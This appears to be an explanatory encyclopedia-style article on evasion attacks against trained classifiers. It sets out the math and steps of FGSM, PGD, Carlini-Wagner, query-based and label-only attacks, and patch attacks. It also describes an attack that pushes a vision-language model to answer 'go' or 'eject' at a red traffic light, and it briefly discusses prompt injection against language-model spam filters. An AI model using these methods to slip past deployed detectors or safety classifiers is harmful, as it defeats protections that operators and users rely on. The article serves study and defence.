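# Evasion attacks on deployed classifiers and the accuracy cost of defending against them

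## What an evasion attack is

In an evasion attack, someone changes an input so that an already trained classifier gives a wrong answer, without changing the classifier itself. For example, a spammer might add innocent words to a message until the filter lets it through, or a researcher might shift a photograph's pixel values, by amounts too small to notice, until an image classifier labels its subject an ostrich. The altered message and photograph are both called adversarial examples.

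Research on evasion attacks began with spam filters in 2004 and drew wide attention about ten years later, after researchers found the same weakness in deep neural networks for images. The best-known defence, adversarial training, trains a model on inputs altered to fool it, with new alterations computed at each training step. Models trained this way resist attacks better but usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and researchers disagree about whether that loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

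### Classifiers, loss and gradients

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, which for an image is a long list of pixel values, and returns one score for each class. The class with the highest score becomes the label. Neural networks usually turn the scores z into probabilities with the softmax formula, pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). A loss function measures how wrong the answer is, commonly with the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the true class.

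Suppose a classifier with only two classes gives a picture of a cat a score of 2.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog". The probability of "cat" is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If a small change to the picture moves the scores to 1.4 and 1.6, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.45, the loss rises to 0.80, and the label becomes "dog".

The scores also depend on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During training, a program computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input instead. This gradient has one entry for every pixel value, and the loss rises if the attacker slightly brightens a pixel whose entry is positive or slightly darkens one whose entry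 is negative.

For a linear classifier, whose score is g(x) = w·x + b, the gradient of the score is w for every input. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) attacked a linear classifier that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Because the gradient was the same at every step, their program kept adding the same heavily weighted keyword until its count reached the permitted maximum, then moved to the next.

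### The budget

Most experiments on images limit the attacker to a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm. A norm is a rule for measuring the size of a change. If δ is the change to an input x, the adversarial example is x + δ, and the norm of δ must be at most ε. The table gives the three most common norms, with their values for a change that adds 3 to one pixel value, subtracts 4 from another and leaves a third alone.

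| Norm | What it measures | Size of the change (+3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity (L∞) | Largest change to any single value | 4 |
| L2 | Square root of the sum of the squared changes | 5 |
| L0 | Number of values that differ | 2 |

L0 is not strictly a norm, but researchers treat it as one. The choice of norm affects what an attack looks like. In *Wild Patterns*, a survey of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) describe the usual effect of an L2 or L∞ limit as a faint blur over the whole image. Limits that favour a few large changes produce specks like salt and pepper.

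A typical L∞ budget is 8/255. Digital images store each colour value of a pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and papers often divide these values by 255 to get a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker move each value by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. A value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and a value of 3 anywhere from 0 to 11, since values can't go below 0. The attacker can change every value in the image at once. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving all of them by 8/255 gives a change with an L2 size of about 1.74.

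### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Three public image collections supply most of the measurements:

- CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, among them cats, ships and aeroplanes.
- CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, in 100 classes.
- ImageNet, in its usual form, has about 1.28 million larger training photographs in 1,000 classes.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack within a stated budget. If a model labels 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly and an attack causes it to mislabel 4,000 of those, its clean accuracy is 90% and its robust accuracy is 50%. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because leaving an image unchanged is always within the budget.

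A robust accuracy figure means little without the attack and budget used to measure it. With a budget of 8/255, each value in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the number of permitted images can be about 3,780 digits long, far too many to test. Experimenters instead run an attack and count the images the model still classifies correctly. A better attack might have found more errors, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the model's true robust accuracy.

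Both measures also need a correct answer to compare the classifier's output with. *When Not to Classify* (2017), a paper on detecting attacks, defines an error as disagreement with the consensus of human judges. With a small perturbation budget, experimenters don't need to consult judges, because they can assume that an image of a cat still shows a cat after its pixel values shift by at most 8/255.

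Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier outputs a label the attacker chose beforehand.

### What the attacker knows

In a full-access (white-box) attack, the attacker knows the model's structure and weights and can compute its gradients. In a limited-access (black-box) attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, or develops the attack on a substitute model and hopes it also works on the real one. Biggio and Roli add a grey-box case in between, where the attacker knows the type of model but has neither its weights nor its training data. Here, that case also counts as limited access.

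Biggio and Roli doubt that anyone attacks with no knowledge of the system. An attacker at least knows what the system is for, and has to know roughly what it examines. For example, if a malware detector analyzes only a program's behavior as it runs, inserting code that never runs won't affect the result.

An attacker needs very few privileges. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, point out that someone who only submits data can influence the output without touching the model or the computers that host it. Tests usually assume the attacker has full access because that is the worst case for the defender, but they don't measure how often real attackers come close to having it.

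### What evasion is not

In a poisoning attack, unlike an evasion attack, the attacker tampers with the training data or the model before the system goes into use. A backdoor resembles evasion because the attacker triggers it later with a special input, such as a stop sign with a particular mark on it. It is still poisoning, since the attacker planted the weakness during training.

In model theft, an attacker sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. The copy may help with a later evasion attack, but the theft itself causes no misclassification.

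Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial changes of the same size. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the two in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One of their small networks made no errors on its training images after they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Adversarial changes averaging 0.058 made it misclassify every image. The errors depend on the direction of the change, and a random direction is very unlikely to cause one.

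Data also change without anyone intending it, as when a hospital buys a new scanner or people begin to write about new subjects. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) distinguished this drift from attack by what the change depends on. Drift happens over time whatever the classifier does, while an adversary changes the data in response to the classifier and will change it again in response to a new one. When they trained filters on one collection of email and used them on another, the filters did only marginally worse than filters trained on the second collection. In their main experiment, deliberate changes did much more damage.

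Prompt injection is a newer kind of attack, in which an attacker places commands in material that a language model will read, and the model follows them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists evasion among the attacks on predictive systems and prompt injection among those on generative ones. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025), a guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, also separates the two, though it sorts attacks by technical method. The distinction is less clear when a language model is used as a classifier, since a hidden command could get a message past a spam filter built on one. The mechanism would still differ from that of evasion, because the attack relies on the model's tendency to follow instructions.

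### Evasion without a small budget

Much real evasion involves changes too large for any small perturbation budget. For example, a spammer whose message was blocked by a filter might rewrite it from scratch to sell the same product. Nearly every word differs, so the change far exceeds any small L0 budget, and it isn't small under any other norm either. This is still an evasion attack by any reasonable definition, because the message is still spam and the filter now passes it without having been altered.

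Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside attached images, where text-based filters could not find it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then added noise to the images.

Such an attacker has to preserve the purpose of the message. In Dalvi and colleagues' model, the spammer makes a change only while it costs less than the delivered message is worth, and stops before the message no longer helps to sell the product. A malware author has a similar limit, because the program still has to work. Evasion therefore includes more than small perturbations, and robust accuracy at 8/255 covers only part of it. A model could have perfect robust accuracy within that budget and still misclassify an input after a larger change that preserves its true label.

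### Origins

Biggio and Roli complain that many papers date the field from 2014, a decade too late. Dalvi and colleagues had already tested evasion against a spam filter. Their filter was naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence from individual words, and one of their two test collections held 481 spam messages and 2,412 legitimate ones. With the mildest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, the filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. A simulated spammer who knew the filter and could add up to 20 words to each message got all 481 through. Swapping words for synonyms got 408 through.

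They also built what was probably the first classifier designed for such an opponent. It missed 93 spam messages containing the added words and blocked no legitimate messages, so the defence did not reduce accuracy in this trial. But the classifier was given the spammer's costs and method, which a real filter would have to guess.

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought it unrealistic that a spammer would know the filter perfectly. Their simulated attacker could only send test messages and observe which ones the filter blocked. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages and measured an attack by the number of words added or disguised, in effect an L0 measure. The median attack needed between 10 and 34 words, depending on the filter and the word list, and took between about 9,000 and 261,000 queries. These figures exclude runs that could not start because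 no change to the message body altered the filter's classification, which made up 16% of runs for one filter and 28% for the other.

Both of these filters were linear, and for a while nonlinear classifiers looked safer. Biggio and Roli quote a 2013 study of a PDF malware detector in which the most aggressive attack its designers could think of succeeded on only 0.025% of malicious files. But the attack was suited to linear classifiers, so the low success rate mostly reflected the weakness of the attack.

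Biggio and colleagues, whose paper first appeared in 2013, followed the gradient of the nonlinear function instead. They allowed the attacker to add keywords to a PDF but not to remove any, since removal tends to corrupt the file. A linear detector failed almost every time after 5 to 10 additions. Attackers with only 100 sample files and a substitute model did nearly as well as attackers with full access. Neural networks seemed to hold out better because their gradients were close to zero over large regions, which left the attack with no direction to follow. Many more attacks succeeded when the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones.

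Szegedy and colleagues were studying what deep networks learn, not security. For an image x and a network f, they looked for the change r with the smallest L2 size that made f(x + r) = l, where l was a chosen wrong label and every pixel stayed in its valid range. They found such a change for every image they tried, usually one that was hard to see, and called the changed images "adversarial examples". Other networks also misclassified some of these images. When examples made for one MNIST model were tested on a different one, the error rate ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair.

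Biggio and Roli object to the belief, left behind by this work, that an adversarial example should change the input as little as possible. The smallest change that fools a model is a good measure of how sensitive the model is, but an attacker has no reason to stop there, because an input that barely crosses the boundary between two classes will fail if the defender moves the boundary slightly. It makes more sense for the attacker to use the whole budget to make the model as wrong as possible, which means finding the δ that maximises the loss L(x + δ, y), where y is the true label, while keeping the norm of δ at or below ε.

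## How the attacks are computed

For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the most damaging change δ that the budget allows. Neural networks have no such formula, so attackers search for a good δ, usually by following the gradient. An attacker who can't compute the gradient has to take it from another model, estimate it from the classifier's outputs, or try changes at random.

### The worst change to a linear score

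Suppose a linear classifier labels an image "cat" if the score w·x is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Adding δ to the image changes the score to w·x + w·δ. An L∞ budget lets the attacker choose each entry of δ separately, anywhere from −ε to ε. To lower the score of a cat picture as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative weight. The score then falls by

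ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Changing each input value by at most ε can lower a linear classifier's score by up to εmn, where n is the number of weights and m is their average absolute size. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) used this formula to argue that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples. The fall in the score grows with n even when ε stays the same, so many invisible changes to a large image can add up to a large change in the output.

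For example, suppose an input has four values with weights 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.3, and the budget is 8/255, or about 0.031. The absolute weights add up to 1.4, so the attacker can lower the score by 0.044. With 3,072 values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, and weights of the same average size, 0.35, the attacker can lower the score by about 34. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, the figure is about 1,650.

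Random noise does much less damage because its effects on the score mostly cancel out. If all the weights in the CIFAR-10 example have the same absolute size and each value moves up or down by 8/255 at random, the score typically shifts by about 0.6 instead of 34.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score of the unaltered image grows with n too. If the four values in the example are 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4, the score is 0.16. The attack lowers it to about 0.12, and the label is still "cat". Repeating the four values 768 times gives an input of 3,072 values with a score of 123, which the attack lowers by 34. The attack removes 27% of the score in both cases, so the larger input is no easier to attack. A larger input helps the attacker only if its score grows more slowly than the sum of the absolute weights,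 for instance because its positive and negative contributions largely cancel.

Tanay and Griffin tested whether images with more pixels make linear classifiers easier to fool, using classifiers that tell handwritten 3s from 7s. They enlarged the MNIST images from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, giving each image 51 times as many pixels. The error rate on unaltered digits was 2.7% at both sizes. The changes needed to make the classifiers mislabel 99% of the digits also looked the same at both sizes, averaging about 0.16 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

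A linear classification problem can be built without adversarial examples. In one such problem, every image had random noise in its left half, and its right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the noise. Following its gradient from an image in the black class turned the right half grey and then white, at which point a person would change the label too.

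One explanation for why these attacks work is that the boundary between classes is tilted. Real images fill only a thin part of the space of possible images, and a boundary can separate them correctly while still tilting so that it passes very close to them. A small step away from the real images then crosses the boundary.

### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that deep networks are close enough to linear for the same attack to work on them. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly, because networks made of them are easier to train. The researchers therefore replaced the weights in the linear formula with the gradient of the loss at the image:

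x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

In the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attacker keeps only the sign of each entry in the loss gradient, moves every input value up or down by the full ε, and clips any that leave the valid range. A value whose gradient entry is 0.001 moves as far as one whose entry is 0.5, because an L∞ limit applies to each value separately. For a targeted attack, the attacker uses the loss for the chosen wrong label and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

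FGSM needs only one gradient per image. In the best-known example, the network GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph of a panda with 57.7% confidence. After an FGSM change with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to one step on the 255-step scale of an ordinary digital image, it labelled the picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reproduces these figures.

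On MNIST, with a much larger budget of 0.25, Goodfellow and colleagues caused a maxout network, which is built from linear pieces, to misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, with a budget of 0.1, the error rate was 87.15%. The researchers took the success of a method that needs so little computation as evidence that the networks are too linear.

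Later measurements give the linear explanation mixed support. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions and the network is exactly linear within each one. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, found every region on the straight line from an image to its FGSM version. If the linear explanation held strictly, the two images would be in the same region, but the line between them crossed many regions, typically more than a line in a random direction did. Gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

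Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, found behavior closer to linear. For 1,000 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, they followed the line from the image to an adversarial example and recorded the target class's score. The score rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a score can rise steadily along one line while the gradient changes a lot in other directions, and the two teams also used different attacks. Linearity seems to be a good enough approximation to compute attacks with little computation, without fully explaining why networks are vulnerable.

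Other explanations attribute adversarial examples to non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a small change can reverse, or to superposition. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts overlap and a change to one affects the readings of others. ResNet-18, for example, computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes from only 512 internal values. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained small networks with a narrow middle layer and used the overlaps to predict the best attack. Attacks found by following the gradient closely matched the prediction, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction). Random changes scored 0. The researchers conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial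 examples but not necessary. According to *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025), no explanation has yet won wide acceptance.

### Projected gradient descent

The gradient changes as the image changes, so a single large step can produce a weak attack. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives error rates under FGSM on ImageNet of about 63% to 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 on the 0–255 pixel scale, so making the budget 16 times larger had little effect.

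Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If xₜ is the image after t steps and α is the size of a step, the next image is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y))),

where Π, the projection, brings the result back within the budget. A typical run goes as follows:

1. Choose a random starting point within the budget around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
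3. Move every value by α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient entry.
4. Bring back any value that is more than ε from its original setting or outside the valid range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then perhaps restart from another random point and keep the worst result.

Suppose the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and a value that was originally 120 has reached 127. The next upward step takes it to 129, and the projection lowers it to 128. FGSM is the special case that takes one step of size ε from the original image.

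Following the gradient could leave the attacker at a local maximum of the loss, with much higher ones nearby. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested for this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each image, the runs ended at many different points, about as far apart as random points within the budget, but the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack that relies only on gradients would do much better than PGD.

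If the conjecture is right, a model that resists PGD should resist all gradient-based attacks. The conjecture covers only these attacks, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated point with a much higher loss could exist where PGD would not find it.

### A demonstration on handwritten digits

Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) compared the two methods in *Evasion Attacks*, a small experiment at Minot State University. They trained a compact undefended network on MNIST for two passes through the data, then attacked it with FGSM and with 20 steps of PGD at a step size of 0.01. The table gives the network's accuracy on the 10,000 test digits.

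| Budget ε (scale 0 to 1) | Same budget out of 255 | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 98.63% | 98.63% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 97.67% | 97.58% |
| 0.05 | 13 | 95.03% | 93.90% |
| 0.10 | 26 | 84.62% | 75.14% |
| 0.15 | 38 | 60.20% | 32.47% |
| 0.20 | 51 | 27.89% | 6.02% |
| 0.30 | 77 | 1.72% | 0.41% |

FGSM and PGD do about equally well with very small budgets, where the gradient changes little. At ε = 0.15, PGD causes many more errors than FGSM. In one example at that budget, the network recognised a 7 with 99.86% confidence, but after FGSM altered the image, it classified it as a 1 with 70.69% confidence.

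The random starting points made little difference. Five runs of PGD at ε = 0.15 gave accuracies between 32.36% and 32.54%. A longer attack would probably have lowered accuracy further, because 20 steps of 0.01 can move a value by at most 0.20. The permitted range at ε = 0.15 is 0.30 wide, so a value that started near one end could not reach the other.

These budgets are large compared with the 8/255 commonly used for CIFAR-10. The network lost only about one percentage point of accuracy at 5/255, and its accuracy collapsed at budgets of 38/255 and above, where the changes are easy to see. Researchers accept such budgets for MNIST because its pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and Goodfellow and colleagues note that people can still read the digits at ε = 0.25. The results therefore show how the attacks work but are weak evidence of how fragile photograph classifiers are at small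 budgets.

Hummel and colleagues also tried rounding the attacked images to 16 levels of grey before classification. Accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.15 rose from 32.47% to 46.56%, still far below the accuracy on clean images.

A separate test used a few text messages altered by hand, for example by replacing letters with digits or adding a polite ending. A spam filter built on a language model caught all the spam among them. Nobody had computed these changes against the filter, so the result doesn't show that the filter would resist an attacker who did.

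### The smallest sufficient change

FGSM and PGD take a budget and look for the most damaging change within it. An attacker can also look for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label, as Szegedy and colleagues did. Carlini and Wagner developed the most widely used method for this, which minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ).

The first term is the squared L2 size of the change. The function f measures how far the image is from getting the target label t. Zᵢ is the network's score for class i before softmax, and f is the highest score among the other classes minus Z_t, or zero if that difference is negative. For example, if the target class scores 1.0 and the highest other class scores 4.0, f is 3.0. Once the target class has the highest score, f is zero and the search minimizes only the size of the change.

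The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too small, the search keeps the change tiny and never reaches the target label. If it is too large, the search reaches the label with a bigger change than necessary. Carlini and Wagner use 20 rounds of binary search, which repeatedly halves the range of possible values, to find the smallest c that works, with up to 10,000 gradient steps in each round. One image can therefore take up to 200,000 gradients, compared with one for FGSM and 20 for PGD in the Minot State experiment. Most of these steps are a safety margin, since the search usually came within 5% of its best result in the first 1,000 steps of a round.

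Every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping values after each step can disrupt the more complicated search methods, so Carlini and Wagner write each value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays in range whatever w is. They then round each value to one of the 256 levels that an image file can hold. If rounding undoes the attack, they restore it by adjusting one value at a time.

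"Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks" tested seven choices of f, the function that the attack minimizes to cause a misclassification, and the best produced changes about a third as large as the worst. Functions based on the softmax probabilities, including the usual cross-entropy loss, worked poorly because their gradients are tiny near a confidently classified image and then grow very quickly. No single value of c, the weight given to f relative to the size of the change, suits both the start of the search and the later steps. In one extreme case, the finished method made an ImageNet classifier give the wrong label after changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value, which moves the value by a single step.

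DeepFool is a faster method for untargeted attacks. It treats the network as linear near the current image, takes the shortest step to the nearest class boundary, and repeats until the label changes. For a two-class linear classifier with weight vector w and score g(x), the distance to the boundary is |g(x)| divided by the L2 norm of w, and one step is enough.

A smallest-change search also estimates robust accuracy at any budget ε. An image counts as robust at ε if the smallest change found for it is larger than ε.

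### One pattern for many images

The methods above compute a new change for each image. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) instead looked for a single pattern v that would change the label of most images when added to them. Their program starts with a blank pattern and goes through a set of sample images. For each image whose label v doesn't yet change, it uses DeepFool to find the smallest extra change that would do so, adds this to v, and projects v back within the budget. It goes through the set repeatedly until v changes the labels of enough images.

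"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" reports tests of patterns computed from 10,000 training images for each of six ImageNet networks, with an L∞ budget of 10/255. On 50,000 other images, the patterns changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the predicted labels, depending on the network. These figures are not quite error rates, because they include changes to labels that were already wrong. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 classes, still changed more than 30% of GoogLeNet's labels.

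The patterns moved most images into a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of image space, so the same change can push many different images into them. They call the patterns "quasi-imperceptible". *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, notes that people can often barely see a 4% distortion, about the size of this budget.

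A universal pattern is convenient for an attacker because it is computed before the input exists. The attacker can then add it to a new image without computing a gradient or querying the classifier.

### Transfer from a substitute model

The attacker trains a substitute model for the same task, sometimes using the target's predictions as labels. The attacker then runs PGD or a similar attack on the substitute and submits the resulting images to the target. Running the attack on the substitute requires no queries to the target.

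Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to the many directions in which a change can fool a model. A change raises the target's loss if it points roughly the same way as the target's gradient, and models trained on similar data tend to learn similar weights. To test this, they made adversarial examples for a maxout network and gave them to a linear classifier. When both models were wrong, their labels matched 84.6% of the time. A much less linear model matched the maxout network only 54.3% of the time. The researchers concluded that linearity accounts for much of transfer but not all.

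Stevinson and colleagues also found that transfer depends on shared structure. In their artificial task, the share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the arrangement of concepts in the networks became the same.

With real photographs, attacks made for one model vary a lot in how well they work on another. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried each universal pattern on the five networks it was not made for, it changed between 39% and 74% of the labels. Of these five, the pattern for VGG-19 worked best on VGG-16, a closely related network, where it changed 73.5% of the labels. VGG-16's own pattern changed 78.3%.

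An attack is more likely to transfer if it makes the substitute model more confident in the wrong label. Carlini and Wagner's method has a setting that makes the search continue until the target class scores higher than every other class by a chosen margin. A larger margin requires a larger change to the image.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

Many image-recognition services return scores along with their labels, and an attacker can use these to measure the gradient. To find the entry for one pixel value, the attacker raises the value by a small amount h, lowers it by h, and compares the resulting losses:

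∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)) / 2h,

where eᵢ is an image with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. This takes two queries for each value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries. A PGD attack of 20 steps would need about 6 million.

*ZOO* (2017) introduced an attack that makes this approach more practical by measuring and updating only a small batch of values at a time. The attack still needs two queries for every value it updates. *GenAttack* (2018), which presents a rival method, criticises coordinate-by-coordinate estimates for requiring too many queries.

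A cheaper method is to change all the values at once in a random direction u. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) gives the usual estimate as

g = ((f(x + μu) − f(x)) / μ) · u,

where f is the quantity that the attacker wants to reduce and μ is a small number. The fraction measures how steeply f rises in direction u. If it is positive, the attacker moves the other way. Each estimate takes two queries whatever the size of the image, but a single one is very rough, because a random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the true gradient. Averaging many estimates gives a better direction and costs more queries.

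### Random search

An attacker can also work by trial and error, without using the gradient. In SimBA, the attacker adds a fixed-size step in one direction, such as a change to a single pixel value, and keeps it if the score of the correct class falls. SimBA-DCT does the same with wave patterns of different frequencies, each of which affects the whole image.

At each iteration, *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) picks a square at a random position in the image, shifts the colours inside it by the full amount the budget allows, and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. The shape suits networks that process an image through small square filters. On ImageNet, with an L∞ budget and no target label, the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier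 method. It sometimes did better than attacks with full access to the model, which can happen when the model's gradients are misleading.

*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods on the harder, targeted task of getting pictures of cats labelled as dogs. It used 150 images per attack and a large budget of 0.1, or about 26/255. Square Attack and SimBA-DCT converged with fewer queries than SimBA. Square Attack failed on 13 of the 150 images, but it was limited to 10,000 iterations, while the SimBA methods had up to 100,000.

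Those 10,000 iterations use about a thirtieth of the queries needed to measure one full gradient for a 224 by 224 image, one value at a time. Random search needs fewer queries because it only checks whether the latest change helped, without estimating the whole gradient.

### Attacks that see only the label

Some classifiers return only a label. Most small changes to an image then have no visible effect, because the label stays the same until the image crosses a class boundary. Label-only attacks therefore start with an image that already gets the wrong label and move it closer to the original.

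In the Boundary Attack, the attacker starts from random noise or a picture of another class. At each iteration, the attacker takes a small random step along the boundary and a small step towards the original image, keeping the new image only if its label is still wrong. The image gradually becomes more like the original while staying misclassified.

HopSkipJump uses queries more efficiently. The attacker first runs a binary search between the current image and the original to find a point almost exactly on the decision boundary. The attacker then tests small random changes to this point, some of which produce the wrong label and others the correct one. Reversing the changes that produce the correct label, then averaging them with the rest, gives roughly the direction that leads deeper into the wrong class. The attacker steps in that direction, uses another binary search to return to the boundary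 at a point closer to the original, and repeats the process.

*Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* (2018) uses labels to measure a smooth quantity that the attacker can reduce, which is the distance from the original image to the boundary in a given direction. The attacker finds this distance by binary search. A random change to the direction makes the distance slightly longer or shorter, and the difference gives a gradient estimate like the one from scores. Each distance takes about 10 queries to measure to one part in a thousand and about 20 to one part in a million, so an estimate that takes 2 queries with scores takes between 20 and 40 with labels.

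| Method | What the attacker sees | Queries to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Nothing during the attack | None, apart from any used to train the substitute |
| Measuring every pixel value | Scores | 301,056 per gradient for a 224 by 224 colour image |
| ZOO | Scores | 2 per value updated |
| Random directions | Scores | 2 per rough gradient estimate |
| SimBA and Square Attack | Scores | 1 or 2 per attempted change |
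| Distance to the boundary | Label only | About 20 to 40 per rough gradient estimate |

The figures are for single steps, and a whole attack may take thousands of them. According to Panebianco and colleagues, label-only methods are generally less efficient than methods that use scores, and transfer attacks are less effective than attacks that query the target. They add that a sudden burst of queries costs money and may alert the service's owner.

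### Patches and a traffic light

An attacker usually can't adjust every pixel a camera records, but might be able to put a sticker on an object. A patch attack confines the change to one area of the image, where pixels can take any valid colour. The attacker computes the gradient as usual but updates only the pixels inside the patch, and the result is often a conspicuous pattern.

The same methods work on vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and produce text. In January 2026, NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* described an attack on a version of the open model PaliGemma 2 with about 3 billion weights. The test image showed a red traffic light, and the prompt asked whether to stop or go. The attacker knew the model and the prompt but could change only the image.

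A language model scores every token (piece of text) that it could produce next, so an attacker can treat it as a classifier with one class per token. NVIDIA's researchers used PGD to reduce a loss, defined as the score for "stop" minus the score for "go". After 4 of 20 steps, "stop" still had the higher score, 13.1 against 11.8, which makes it almost 4 times as likely as "go" under softmax. By step 8, "go" scored 13.3 and "stop" 9.1. By step 20, "go" scored 13.7 and "stop" 5.6, which makes "go" more than 3,000 times as likely.

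The attacker can target answers other than the two the designers had in mind. When the researchers replaced "go" with "eject" in the loss, the model answered "eject". Software that acts on a language model's output therefore has to handle answers nobody planned for, whereas an ordinary two-class classifier can give only one wrong answer for any input.

The researchers also made a patch for the same picture, optimising a white square to imitate a sticker. It worked in the digital image, but they warn that a printed version would probably fail, because it would need to line up with the scene to the exact pixel. Shadows, lighting and camera noise would also interfere.

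The usual remedy is Expectation Over Transformation. At each step, the attacker randomly shifts, rotates or brightens the image, or adds noise to it, and updates the patch to reduce the average loss over many such versions. NVIDIA also mentions a setting without a camera, in which an AI agent operates a computer from screenshots and the attacker controls only a banner advertisement on a web page. Lighting and camera noise would not affect that patch, but its position on the screen could.

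## Evasion of classifiers in actual use

Researchers usually run their attacks against models of their own. The claim that the same attacks threaten classifiers in actual use, such as spam filters, malware detectors and the cameras in cars, depends on four premises:

1. Deployed classifiers have the same weakness as laboratory models.
2. The attacker can get feedback from the deployed classifier or build a good substitute for it.
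3. The altered input still works after cameras, compression and other processing have changed it.
4. The attack pays better than a cruder way to reach the same goal.

Each premise holds for some systems and fails for others.

### Gmail's malware filter

Gmail checks attachments in three stages. A quick scan looks for the signatures of known malware. A classifier then identifies the file type and routes the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs, which looks for subtler signs of malware. Google splits the work because running every advanced scanner on every file would be too slow and expensive. Magika, one of the routing classifiers, is a neural network that reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file. According to Google, Magika identified file types 12% better than the earlier rule-based tools, and 11% more files reached specialised scanners as a result.

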